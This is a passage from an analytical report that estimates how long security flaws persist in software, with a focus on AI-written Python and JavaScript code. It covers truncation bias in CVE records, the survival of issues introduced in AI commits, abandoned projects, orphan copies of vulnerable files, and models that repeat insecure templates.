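| 3 years | 71% | 1.9 years |
| 6 years | 51% | 2.5 years |
| 12 years | 32% | 2.9 years |
| 30 years | 15% | 3.2 years |

If flaws enter the code at a steady rate over ten years, the last column cannot exceed 3.3 years, a third of that period, however long the flaws actually persist. When the measured mean is close to that limit, a small error in it causes a very large error in the estimate of the true mean.

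An analyst who knows when each flaw entered the code can correct for this. If a flaw entered *a* years before the study ended, the longest lifetime it could have shown is *a*. With a constant removal rate h, the probability density of its lifetime t, given that somebody found it in time, is

h · exp(−h·t) / (1 − exp(−h·a)).

The denominator is the chance that somebody would have found the flaw before the study ended. The analyst multiplies these terms for all the flaws and chooses the h that makes the product largest. For the example project, this gives a removal rate of about one sixth a year, which matches the true rate.

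If flaws had entered the eleven projects at a steady rate for twenty years, correcting the mean of 4.1 years measured from the CVE records would give a true mean of about seven years. This estimate is rough because the projects differ in age. It would be higher if the projects had grown, because more of their flaws would be recent, and recent flaws have had less time to reach a long measured lifetime.

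The correction also assumes that every flaw has the same removal rate. If a tenth of all flaws were in code that nobody will ever examine, the found flaws would look the same, so no calculation on them could reveal that tenth.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) compared versions of the OpenBSD operating system by counting only flaws reported within four years of each release, and only for releases at least four years old. This doesn't give a mean lifetime, but it allows the same amount of time for flaws to be found in every version.

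Without such a window, comparisons between years can mislead. Qu reports that developers found 69 percent of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, against 31 percent for 2014 and none for 2010, and describes this as real progress. Qu warns that recent bugs can't yet have long lifetimes, but the percentages have the same problem because they include only bugs found so far. Bugs from 2022 that will take a decade to find are missing from the total, which raises the share found quickly. The zero for 2010 is also implausible for 1,033 bugs. Few kernel developers wrote `Fixes:` lines before about 2013, so quick repairs from 2010 are probably missing from the data. Some of the improvement may be real, but these figures can't show how much.

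Truncation may also explain why lifetimes seem to be growing. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average lifetime of the flaws fixed in a given year rose by about 43 days per year, with clear increases in Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server and no particular trend in Firefox. If the project in the example kept going, the mean lifetime of the flaws being fixed would be 2.2 years at the end of year five, 3.7 years at the end of year ten and 5.3 years at the end of year twenty. Between years ten and twenty, the mean would rise by about 58 days a year because an older project has older flaws to find, even though neither the quality of the code nor the effort to search it had changed.

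The best remedy for this bias is a list of flaws that doesn't depend on anyone having reported them. An early study of the Linux and BSD kernels by Chou and colleagues came close to this by running automatic checks on successive versions, which also found bugs that nobody had fixed yet. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to estimate a mean bug lifetime of 1.8 years. Iannone and colleagues use the same estimator, but every flaw in their data has a fix, so there are no unfixed flaws for it to account for and the bias remains.

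### Whether searching uses up the flaws

The correction assumes that developers will find the remaining flaws at the same rate as the earlier ones. Security researchers have debated this assumption since the early 2000s, usually by asking whether finding and fixing flaws makes software noticeably safer.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked at single releases of a program, because a release gains no new code after publication. If a release has N flaws and each has a constant chance b of discovery per year, the number found per year should fall as N·b·exp(−b·t), where t is the number of years since release. He could not rule out from his data that this yearly number stays constant for long periods. He acknowledged "extensive and unmeasurable censoring", meaning truncation.

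The dispute matters for a forecast because if the number of flaws found each year stays nearly flat, that implies many are still undiscovered. Suppose one release has 100 flaws and a discovery rate of 0.2 a year. People find 18 in the first year and 3 in the tenth, and about 14 remain after ten years. Another release has 1,000 flaws and a rate of 0.02. People find 20 in the first year and 17 in the tenth, and about 820 remain. The first-year counts are similar, but the mean lifetime of a flaw is five years in the first release and fifty in the second.

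Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD because its developers had long given priority to security. If vulnerability reports did not fall there, they presumably would not fall in less careful projects. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported between 1998 and 2005, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws fell significantly but slowly over the seven and a half years, and the flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. At the end, at least 61 percent of the lines of code were unchanged from the first version studied, so the old code still strongly influenced the security of the whole system.

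Neither side measured how hard people were searching. Fewer reports could mean fewer flaws or fewer searchers, and the rate of reports could stay constant while the number of flaws shrank if more people joined the search. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server, the number of people committing security fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. This doesn't show which causes which, but it means a count of fixes can't be used as a count of remaining flaws.

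In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Known vulnerabilities per line fell in almost every OpenBSD release, and Firefox showed a similar pattern. The flaw density of new code, however, rose and fell without a clear trend. The median vulnerability lifetime, counted from the release that first contained the flaw, was 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 in Firefox.

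That density falls partly because people had less time to find flaws in newer releases. They had only a year for a release from 2019, but two decades for one from 1999. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this for the last few releases, but a tenth of OpenBSD's flaws lasted more than seven years, so the undercount must reach back about fourteen releases. The same problem affects their finding that buffer overflows (writes or reads beyond the end of a block of memory) lasted a median of 1,073 days if they entered OpenBSD before 2011 and 603 days if they entered later, because the longest lifetime they could have recorded for the later ones was nine years.

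The evidence that flaws gradually run out is strongest in old code that nobody changes. The best example is the OpenBSD study, where the stock of flaws slowly shrinks. In a growing project, new flaws replace the ones that developers remove. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no sign that developers were running out of new flaws and turning to old ones, since the curve of lifetimes kept its shape while its mean grew. They did see signs of maturity in Chromium, where the gap between the age of the code and the age of the flaws is widening.

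Their data on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until it fails, also suggest that a better tool can find flaws in code that seemed thoroughly searched. Fuzzers became common in open-source work around 2016, yet the lifetimes of memory flaws in Linux followed the same trend as those of other flaws. Fuzzing of the kernel's USB drivers found a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019. Two of the five longest-lived flaws in the hand-checked data were in this code and lasted about 13 years. The AI bug-finders of 2026 may uncover such flaws on a larger scale.

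### What carries over to AI-written Python and JavaScript

The same method applies fully to AI-written code, but the truncation problem is more severe. If assistants had added flaws at a steady rate for three years, the average lifetime of the flaws found so far could not exceed one year, however long such flaws really last. Because the amount of AI code is growing, the limit is even lower.

The measured lifetimes apply less well to AI-written code. The eleven projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied are in C or C++, where programmers manage memory by hand, and many of their flaws are memory errors. Python and JavaScript manage memory automatically, and the issues that Liu and colleagues found most often in AI commits were unsafe file paths and text templates. Li and Paxson's lower bounds suggest that such flaws are removed sooner, with medians of 230 days for SQL injection and 290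 for cross-site scripting (getting a web page to run an attacker's code), compared with 781 for buffer overflows. Iannone and colleagues also found that input-validation flaws disappeared earlier than others.

The differences between vulnerability types may come from the projects rather than the flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the differences disappeared when they compared types within a project. Li and Paxson couldn't make that comparison because most of their projects had only one vulnerability in the data. Web applications may have more users who come across problems, or developers who rewrite the code more often. Either would shorten the lifetimes of vulnerabilities in actively maintained web code. The programming language seems to matter little. Iannone and colleagues found that almost all languages followed the overall curve, except TypeScript, which had too few cases to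 draw a conclusion.

The bigger doubt is how many people examine AI-written code for flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues included only projects with at least 100 CVEs, which many people examine. Much AI-written code is in small repositories that no security researcher will open. If the owner abandons such a project, almost no flaws will be removed from its source. Qu also found that in 30 percent of cases, the person who introduced a kernel bug fixed it. If an agent wrote the code and nobody read it closely, there may be no such person. But young projects change quickly, and rewriting code removes flaws that nobody has noticed. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetime of flaws closely follows the average age of a project's code, so fast turnover should shorten that lifetime.

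For maintained Python and JavaScript projects, a reasonable starting range for the mean lifetime is 2.6 to about seven years. The low end is the uncorrected figure from Iannone and colleagues, and the high end is a rough correction of the C and C++ record. The range should apply only to flaws that survive the first months, because the CVE data contain little information about flaws removed sooner. For abandoned projects, the historical record provides no usable upper limit on lifetime.

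## Measuring how long AI-written flaws stay

Researchers can scan a repository on the day an AI commit arrives and again later to see which flaws remain. This avoids truncation, because the scanner lists flaws whether or not anybody has discovered them. But the record covers little more than a year, and the flaws are scanner warnings, some of which are false alarms.

### The share still present, by age

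Liu and colleagues tracked 464,900 of the issues they had counted, from the AI commit that introduced each one to the latest version of the repository. They ran the same scanners on the latest version of each affected file, even if it had been renamed, and looked for the same warning next to the same code. They counted an issue as gone if someone had deleted or rewritten the file.

| Time since the AI commit | Issues | Still present | Share |
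|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |
| All | 464,900 | 105,364 | 22.7% |

Of these issues, 89.3 percent are code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain. Only 4.7 percent are security issues, and Liu and colleagues give no separate survival rate for them. That rate can't be inferred from the overall one, because there are so few security issues. Even if all 22,687 had survived, they would make up only about a fifth of the surviving issues, so their survival rate could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

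Security issues may well last longer than the average flaw. Many code smells and outright errors are easy to notice. When Claude added an unused variable to Stirling-PDF, a PDF editor, an automatic style check flagged it and the maintainer removed it the next day. An undefined variable that Devin added to the web-scraping tool Firecrawl made the program fail, and the maintainer fixed it after 42 days. An unsafe file path, by contrast, works normally until somebody attacks it. Developers do sometimes remove insecure code on purpose. The Copilot commit that passed text to the system's command line used a risky option, which a later commit, also written with Copilot's help, removed to "improve code security".

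The survival check has errors of its own. On the 99 issues that the researchers judged by hand, it was right 84.8 percent of the time. The published accuracy, precision and recall fit only one set of counts: 48 issues were really still present, of which the check caught 39, and 51 were really gone, of which it listed 6 as present. If s is the true share still present and these error rates hold for the whole dataset, then

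0.81s + 0.12(1 − s) = 0.227,

which gives a true share of about 16 percent.

Almost half of the 99 hand-checked issues in the same sample were still present, against 22.7 percent in the full data, and chance can't explain so large a gap. The researchers drew the sample from commits they had already verified, so a commit that introduced very many issues probably had less influence on the sample than on the totals. If so, a few large commits whose issues soon disappeared lowered the overall rate, and the issues in a typical commit last longer than the table suggests.

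### Why the table gives no half-life

The removal rate implied by the first row is far too high for the oldest issues. Issues under three months old are about six weeks old on average, and 21.3 percent of them remain. If issues are removed at a constant rate h per month, then exp(−1.5h) = 0.213, so h is about 1.03 and the half-life is about 20 days. At that rate, only two of the 21,421 issues in the oldest group would be left after nine months, but Liu and colleagues found 4,893.

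Estimating a constant removal rate from the oldest group also fails. If 22.8 percent of flaws remain after ten months, the rate is about 0.15 a month, and 80 percent should remain after six weeks.

A curve with two groups of flaws fits better:

S(t) = (1 − q) · exp(−h·t) + q · exp(−g·t).

Here q is the lasting fraction, h is the fast removal rate of the other flaws, and g is the slow removal rate of the lasting ones. After a few months the first term is nearly zero, so the share of flaws that remains is close to q. The three groups older than three months have a combined survival rate of 24 percent, so q is about 0.24. Estimating q from each group separately gives values between 0.19 and 0.28.

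If q were 0.194, the lowest value in the table, and the youngest issues were spread evenly over three months, the flaws outside the lasting fraction would survive about two days on average. Some fixes are that quick. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, a developer responded to an automated reviewer's comments by correcting, within hours, an error handler that Claude Code had written. But it is unlikely that developers repaired three quarters of all issues within days.

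Many of those issues probably never reached the main version. Liu and colleagues collected commits from every branch but looked for surviving issues only in the latest revision, and they do not mention excluding unmerged branches. An issue on such a branch would count as gone even though nobody had fixed it. The inflow formula already multiplies by the share of code merged, so also multiplying by the 22.7 percent survival rate would discount unmerged code twice. If 60 percent of issues were merged and the rest all counted as gone, the survival rate among merged issues would be 38 percent.

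Differences between the groups also affect the share still present. It goes from 21 percent to 28, 19 and then 23, whereas the survival function of a single group can only fall. AI commits from 2025 came from different models than those from early 2026, and perhaps from different kinds of project. One large cleanup could also change the figures in a whole row.

The table contains even less information about the slow rate g. If the lasting flaws had a mean lifetime of 2.6 years, the low end of the range from human-written code, the share of the original flaws still present would fall from 24 to 18 percent over nine months. With a mean of seven years, it would fall to 22 percent. The rows already differ by nine points for other reasons, so nobody could use these data to tell either decline from no decline. The assumed lifetime matters much more after ten years, when a mean of 2.6 years would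 leave 0.5 percent of the original flaws, a mean of seven years 6 percent, and no decline 24 percent.

### How soon developers change merged AI code

Measuring a line's lifetime from its merge avoids the problem of unmerged branches. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests added to 215 repositories, about half attributed to AI agents and half to people. They followed each line until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, which was at least five months after every merge.

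The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.93. This is the rate at which developers changed agent lines divided by the rate at which they changed human lines in the same repository. On any given day, developers were about 17 percent less likely to change an untouched agent line than an untouched human one. By the end of the study, they had changed 28.0 percent of agent lines and 34.5 percent of human lines.

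That result gives every pull request the same weight. Rahman and colleagues explain this choice with an invented repository in which one human pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, while 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. Developers changed 91 percent of the lines in that repository but only 1 percent of the pull requests. When each line in the actual data counts equally, the hazard ratio moves to 0.91 with an interval of 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference is no longer significant.

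The gap between agent and human code also takes time to appear. The ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks, 0.85 from then to day 90, and 0.65 after that. If this pattern is real, old AI code changes more slowly than old human code, which matters for the lasting fraction. But most of the difference arose in pull requests from the supervised agents, which came later in the year than the human ones. When the comparison included only code merged into the same repository in the same month, the ratio for those agents was 0.96, with an interval too wide to show whether the gap is real. Claude Code, which leaves more labelled commits than any other agent, contributed only 31 of the pull requests.

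Other researchers have reached different conclusions. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line added to 182 active projects between May 2025 and May 2026. At the end, 75.8 percent of agent lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6 percent of human lines. However, the hazard ratio was 1.11, meaning that agent lines were changed at a slightly higher rate than human lines of the same age, though the interval of 0.85 to 1.45 is also consistent with no difference. The raw survival rates don't account for age, and the agent lines were younger on average, so developers had less time to change them.

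In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how far such findings depend on method. They analysed one set of lines in 88 ways, varying how they tracked a line through later edits, what counted as a change and how they calculated uncertainty. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, almost none of the analyses found that the code was changed sooner than human code. For Devin, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories found that developers changed the code sooner, but only 3 did once the calculation allowed for lines in the same repository tending to change together. Randomly shuffled labels produced as many such results. These findings give forecasters no good reason to assume that ordinary editing removes AI code faster than human code.

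These line counts also help to bound the lasting fraction, because a flaw usually stays as long as its line does, unless somebody adds a check elsewhere. About 70 to 75 percent of merged agent lines were unchanged at the end of these studies, but only 23 percent of the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked were still present. Either developers remove flawed lines much faster than other lines, or much of the early removal happens before the merge. For merged flaws in active projects, a reasonable range for the lasting fraction is 15 to 50 percent. The low end is the error-corrected rate from Liu and colleagues, and the high end is from their hand-checked sample. The line survival rate is a rough upper limit above both.

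### Few of the changes are security fixes

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues used keywords in commit messages to sort the commits that changed code written by AI agents. New features, refactoring and other improvements accounted for 38.3 percent of these commits, and bug fixes for 35.6 percent. Tests and security together accounted for 3.9 percent, almost the same as the 3.5 percent for human-written code. Most flaws that disappear must therefore be removed as a side effect of other work.

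Measuring even that small share requires careful counting. One of the security keywords was "auth", and a looser search also found it inside "Co-authored-by", the label that agents add to their commits. That search raised the share of test and security commits to 29.7 percent for agent code and 18.8 percent for human code. An analyst relying on those figures would overestimate how much developers were doing to secure AI code.

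Xia and Miller also examined why developers changed the code. Developers changed agent lines in corrective commits, mainly bug fixes, 1.49 times as fast as human lines. For security fixes, the ratio was 1.20 with an interval of 0.82 to 1.75, so there may be no difference. Within 180 days, bug-fix commits had changed only 4.0 percent of agent lines and 2.7 percent of human lines. The follow-up by Rahman and colleagues found that the result for corrective commits depends on how the analyst classifies commit messages.

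Xia and Miller also ran Semgrep on both groups. Agent commits introduced security warnings 1.14 times as often per line as human commits, and severe warnings 1.51 times as often. This is better evidence than the earlier comparisons gave that AI code is somewhat less secure per line, at least in active projects. If flaws from agents are fixed no faster than human ones, they will also accumulate faster per line of code.

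Careless review could make AI-written flaws last longer. Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that AI-introduced defects persist longer when review is shallow, but they report no measurements of how long defects lasted. They do note that larger AI-written patches tend to receive more superficial scrutiny. Xia and Miller provide indirect evidence. Where the share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, the rate at which developers changed agent lines, relative to human lines, was about 6 percent higher. Developers in those projects may be making corrections after the merge that others make before it, which would leave the flaws in the main version for a time. However, the effect is only just significant, and the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explain just 6 percent of the variation between projects.

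### Projects that nobody maintains

All of these measurements come from projects that somebody still works on, largely because the researchers selected them that way.

| Source | Starting list | Projects kept | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 587,118 | 6,299 | At least 100 stars; production code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript |
| Xia and Miller | 2,860 | 182 | Regular agent activity; at least ten commits a month for six months |
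| Rahman and colleagues | 816 | 215 | Licence, releases and at least two contributors; not archived |

The star requirement alone removed 98 percent of the repositories in which Liu and colleagues had detected AI commits. Even research on vibe coding filters by stars. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) covers 335 projects whose creators call them vibe-coded, and it requires five stars and drops archived repositories to exclude abandoned projects.

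These selection steps give a crude estimate of abandonment. Rahman and colleagues removed 100 of 666 projects because they were archived, had no releases or had only one contributor, so at most 15 percent were archived. Archiving makes a repository read-only, but many owners stop working without doing it, so the share of abandoned projects could be higher. Of the projects that Xia and Miller tested, 93 percent failed their activity rules, but many of those were still active and seldom used agents. For established projects, 15 percent is a usable starting assumption.

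Flaws probably stay longer in small applications that AI tools wrote almost entirely. Their owners may be unable to read the code, and an agent repairs nothing unless somebody asks it to. Figures from Deng and colleagues imply that about 11,000 new Lovable applications go live each day, or about 4 million a year. If half of these are abandoned within a year, each year adds about 2 million unmaintained applications to the web. The daily figure is uncertain, and the half is a guess because Deng and colleagues did not measure an abandonment rate.

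Outsiders can do little about flaws in programs that nobody maintains. Most vulnerabilities reported in bulk remain unfixed, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, and a project without a maintainer has nobody to read the reports.

Even a modest amount of abandonment can leave abandoned projects with most of the flaws that remain in the long run. If a tenth of all merged flaws are in projects whose owners later leave, and half of those are still in the code at the last commit, then 5 percent of all merged flaws will stay because nobody will remove them. The other nine tenths, with a lasting fraction of 24 percent and a mean lifetime of 2.6 to seven years, would leave between 0.5 and 5 percent of the original total after ten years. Abandoned projects would then hold at least half of the surviving flaws.

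Those flaws last until somebody switches the program off. Most of the web applications that Deng and colleagues collected were not online, and a flaw in code that nobody runs does no harm unless someone copies the code or puts it online. If 30 percent of the abandoned applications that are online get switched off each year, about 3 percent of them will still be running after ten years, compared with about 60 percent if only 5 percent get switched off each year.

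Nobody has published that rate for AI-built applications, but measuring it would be simple. A researcher could take the 984 live applications that Deng and colleagues identified and check each month whether each site still responds and whether its code has changed. Sites still online at the end would be censored observations, and the Kaplan–Meier method would estimate the share of abandoned applications still running at each age.

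## Allowing for copies and for the same flaw written many times

The survival curves so far follow a flaw in the repository where someone first committed it. Fixing it there does not fix the copies, which include pasted snippets, forks, and vendored files (files copied from one project and checked into another). Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022), in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, call a flaw an orphan vulnerability if it remains in copied code after developers have fixed it in another project.

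AI assistants add a second route, because one model can write the same insecure lines into thousands of projects that have never shared code. The inflow already includes these flaws, since it counts every AI commit that adds one, but a forecast needs a separate allowance for the copies people make afterwards.

### Pasted code

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with code that readers can paste. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) extracted the security-related code from its Android discussions. They labelled part of it by hand as secure or insecure and trained a classifier to label the rest. This gave them 1,161 insecure snippets. They then searched 1,305,820 free Google Play apps for these snippets, comparing the structure of the code so that small differences in the text would not hide a match.

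In total, 196,403 apps, or 15 percent, contained at least one insecure snippet, and 180,388 of them contained the same one. That snippet accepts any server security certificate without checking it, so an attacker who controls the connection can pose as the server. Stack Overflow users had posted warnings about it. Overall, snippets with warnings appeared in apps more often than snippets without them, perhaps because popular code attracts more comments.

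Fischer and colleagues could not prove that the code came from Stack Overflow, since the website and the apps might both have taken it from somewhere else. Their figures also cover only the code present at one time, so they show how far one flaw can spread but not how quickly it is removed. Correcting the original post would not have changed any of the apps.

### Files checked into other projects

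Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus traced whole files with World of Code, an index of nearly all public source code. They started from the commit that fixed a known vulnerability, listed the earlier versions of the repaired file, and searched for every project that had ever contained one of them. Then they checked which version each project now had. The table gives their 2021 counts for three vulnerabilities in a library for reading PNG images and in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

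| Vulnerability | Date of fix | Projects with a vulnerable version | With a known fixed version | With some other version | With the file deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| libpng, CVE-2017-12652 | August 2017 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 | 28,376 |
| OpenSSL, CVE-2021-3449 | March 2021 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 | 253 |
| OpenSSL, Heartbleed | April 2014 | 121 | 3,156 | 211 | not given |

More than three years after the libpng fix, 56 percent of the projects that had ever contained a vulnerable version still had one. Most projects that had contained Heartbleed removed it, probably because it was one of the most publicised flaws in internet history. Of the 121 projects that still had it, 113 had shown no activity since before the fix.

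These counts include forks, and many people fork a project only to suggest a change. When the researchers merged related repositories, the number of projects with the newer OpenSSL flaw fell from 1,614 to 132. A forecast that counted every fork as a separate program would have overstated the number of copies twelvefold. Some of the 132 were very popular, though, and four had more than 10,000 stars.

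To test whether a warning would help, the researchers also sent patches to the maintainers of 82 independent, recently active projects that still contained the libpng flaw. GitHub's Dependabot, which warns projects about vulnerable components, had flagged none of these projects because it checks declared dependencies, and they had copied the files instead. Within two weeks, seven maintainers accepted the patch, one updated the library, two declined and 72 did not reply.

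### How few copies anyone repairs

Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023), in *Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain*, repeated the search for 3,615 vulnerable files, leaving out ordinary forks. They found 3,044,644 copies of 3,014 of the files in about 719,000 projects. In 95.4 percent of cases the copy had the same folder path as the original, which suggests that people usually copy a whole component. Two thirds of the JavaScript copies were in components that people had downloaded with a package manager and then committed along with their own files.

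Only 3.3 percent of the copies had later changed to a fixed version, 2.3 percent had changed in some other way, and 94.4 percent were still identical to a vulnerable version. But the researchers excluded projects that had deleted the file or gone offline, so the 3.3 percent counts repairs only among copies that still exist. The share removed in any way must be higher.

The libpng figures suggest how much higher. A hand check of ten projects in the "other version" column found that eight had fixed the flaw. If the same proportion held for all 20,274 projects in that column, about 40 percent of the projects that ever had a vulnerable libpng file would have got rid of it, mostly by deletion. This estimate relies on a small sample and a single library.

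Half of the copies that developers repaired were fixed less than 80 days after the original fix or the copying, whichever came later. In projects with at least 100 stars, half of the repaired copies took more than three years. Both figures leave out copies that nobody repaired, so neither is a median lifetime for all copies. An analyst should treat the unrepaired copies as censored, and the Kaplan–Meier curve would then probably stay above 50 percent for the whole period of the data.

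Przymus and colleagues also used World of Code, but their 34-day median doesn't measure how long orphan copies last, because it covers only projects whose commits mention the CVE. A project with an orphan copy usually has no reason to mention the CVE.

Most of the copies may do little harm. Of the projects that contained them, 61 percent had ten commits or fewer and 71 percent had a single author. The search also counted every version before the fix as vulnerable, although some must date from before the flaw, and a program may not use a vulnerable file it contains. But the search missed every copy that someone had edited before committing it, because World of Code matches fingerprints that change with a single character. Comparing billions of file versions for similarity is too slow. *MOVERY* (Woo, Hong and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool to find vulnerable code that people modified after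 copying it, which an analyst could run on a smaller set of projects.

Maintainers often act on reports that reach them. Reid, Rahkema and Walden wrote to popular projects that had published a security contact. Two thirds answered, and half had fixed or removed the copied file within a month. However, only 1.7 percent of all the projects with orphan copies had published one.

### The same flaw in unrelated projects

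An advisory identifies a package and the versions it affects. Suppose an assistant writes the same unsafe database query into 1,000 separate applications and a researcher reports the flaw in one of them. No fork, shared file or declared dependency connects that application to the other 999, so the advisory does not alert their owners.

Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects, and they attribute this to shared models. They give no count of these templates, so the claim can't be used as a number in a forecast. They did measure a clustering of AI-written flaws in certain types. Their detector classified as AI-written 50.7 percent of the samples of one type of output-escaping flaw and 43.1 percent of the samples of one type of weak cryptography. These are the highest values among many types, so chance may have raised them,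 and the detector's errors also affect them.

The replay test by Deng and colleagues gives better evidence that models repeat the same flaws. In it, GPT-5.6-Terra reintroduced the original flaw in about a quarter of runs. If 1,000 developers asked for similar features under similar conditions, roughly 250 of them would get the same flaw without any copying. This extrapolation is uncertain because the test used only tasks that had already produced a flaw once, and nobody has counted how often developers make such similar requests.

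Repetition also makes flaws easier to find. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) describes an automated search of GitHub for one insecure pattern that lets an attacker read files outside the folder a program is meant to serve. The pattern first appeared around 2010 and spread through programming forums and learning materials. The search found 1,756 exploitable projects or files, and the same pipeline tested the attack, wrote a patch and prepared a report to the maintainer. The method worked the same way whether someone had pasted the code, learned the habit from a tutorial or received it from a chatbot.

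The same approach should work for much AI-written code, since two Semgrep rules flagged most of the security issues that Liu and colleagues found. Someone still has to decide which cases are exploitable. The approach works badly for missing checks, such as the access-control flaws in the applications that Deng and colleagues audited, because whether a check is missing depends on what each application is supposed to protect.

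Shared templates make a forecast less certain even if the average removal rate stays the same. Suppose 10,000 flaws each have a 22 percent chance of removal in a year. If the removals are independent, about 2,200 flaws will be removed, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than 100. If all 10,000 come from one template, and there is a 22 percent chance that someone writes a search rule for it and gets every copy fixed, the average is still 2,200, but either all of the flaws are removed or none are. Real cases lie between these extremes. An attacker can also write such a rule before defenders do and use it to find the vulnerable copies.

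### Whether flaws return through training data

Code models learn from public code, which now includes their own output. This could form a loop in which a model writes an insecure pattern, developers publish it, and a later model learns it. Researchers have measured parts of this loop, but not the whole.

Training data contain known flaws. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) studied The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, using World of Code to check whether a later commit had changed each file version. In the smaller, cleaned edition, 19,944 file versions had a successor whose commit message named a CVE, covering 6,947 different CVEs. The median date of the commits that updated files was June 2020, about four years before the collection was released, so many of the corrected versions were available in time to be included.

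Those files make up only 0.02 percent of the 87 million in the cleaned edition. The figure leaves out undiscovered flaws and those whose fixes do not mention a CVE. It may also include harmless files, because a commit that names a CVE can change other files too. A data set collected before a repository removes a flaw can still contain it afterward, which matters more for the forecast.

Second, models reproduce old insecure patterns. According to *Eradicating the Unseen*, chatbots wrote the file-access pattern even when the researchers asked for secure code. This is probably because the pattern was common in the text and code they learned from. Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that there is no direct test of how flaws in a training set affect a model's output. Such a test would compare the code written by two otherwise identical models, one trained with the flawed files and one without.

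The last part, in which AI-written flaws make later models worse, is conjecture. Even if it happens, failure rates need not rise indefinitely. If each new model's failure rate on security-sensitive tasks is 40 percent for reasons unrelated to its predecessors, plus one tenth of the previous model's rate, it settles at about 44 percent. It would keep rising only if each model passed on its whole failure rate. The pass rate Veracode reported was 55 percent in one year and 56 in the next, which gives no sign of a strong feedback loop, although improvements in training could hide a weak one. Filtering the training data is one possible response, and it belongs with the other changes to training.

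A forecast should therefore leave the loop out of its main estimate. If later evidence supports the loop, the forecast should include it in the inflow, as more flaws per commit from new models.

### Adding copies to the survival curve

Copying is simpler to include. Let r be the rate at which copies of a flaw disappear and b the rate at which each existing copy gives rise to new ones, both per year. Over a short interval Δt, a population of N copies gains b·N·Δt and loses r·N·Δt. Starting from N₀ copies, the expected number after t years is

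N(t) = N₀ · exp((b − r)·t).

If b is zero, this is the exponential survival curve from before. If b is smaller than r, the flaw still dies out, with a half-life of 0.69/(r − b). If b is larger than r, the number of copies grows, even if each copy lasts only a few years.

Alexopoulos and colleagues measured a mean lifetime of 4.1 years, which gives r = 0.243 a year. The values of b in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rate for insecure code from AI assistants.

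| b, new copies per copy per year | Half-life | Copies after ten years, per 100 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 years | 9 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 years | 24 |
| 0.2 | 16 years | 65 |
| 0.3 | none; the number doubles in 12 years | 177 |

Copying at a rate of b = 0.2, or one new copy a year for every five existing copies, makes the half-life more than five times as long. When b is close to r, a small error in either rate can change the estimate from slow decline to growth.

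An analyst could measure b and r with World of Code, which Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) used in *Beyond Dependencies* to record the date on which each file version first appeared in each project. The analyst could follow copies of files with known flaws for a year. If 1,000 copies exist on average during the year, 200 new ones appear and 50 disappear, then b is 0.2 and r is 0.05. It would be best to measure b separately before and after the original project publishes its fix, because people who copy from the original afterwards get the repaired version. Pasted snippets would need a structural search like the one in the Android study, repeated on the same programs over time.

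The existing counts show that b differs greatly between files. Jahanshahi and colleagues found 23.9 billion copies among 15.7 billion file versions, an average of 1.5 copies each. But 93 percent of the versions had never been copied exactly, and the rest had about 22 copies each. Using an average b for every flaw can therefore underestimate how many copies remain. Suppose 93 percent of flaws have b = 0 and 7 percent have b = 0.3, with r = 0.243 for all of them. After ten years there are 21 copies for every 100 original flaws, and 60 percent of them come from the small group. Using the average b of 0.021 for every flaw would predict only 11.

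AI-written code probably spreads less through file copying than the C code in the older studies. Other projects copied 15.2 percent of C files within two years of the files' creation, but only 6.4 percent of Python files, 6.3 percent of TypeScript files and 5.5 percent of JavaScript files. Unlike the other three languages, C has no package manager that most programmers use. The share of JavaScript files copied fell more steeply after the package manager npm appeared in 2010. Programmers who once pasted code from a website may now ask an assistant for it, which would lower b and raise the inflow, though this is a guess.

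The value of r is as doubtful as that of b. The 0.243 comes from flaws that maintainers found in their own well-known projects, whereas most people with an orphan copy never hear of the fix. If copies disappeared at a rate of 0.05 a year, half would be gone after 14 years without further copying, but their number would grow if b were above 0.05. That growth could not continue forever, because a limited number of programs need a given piece of code and people eventually stop using old components. The formula is therefore safest for periods of about ten years or less, with separate removal rates for the original flaw and its copies.

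## Adding the delay before fixes reach users

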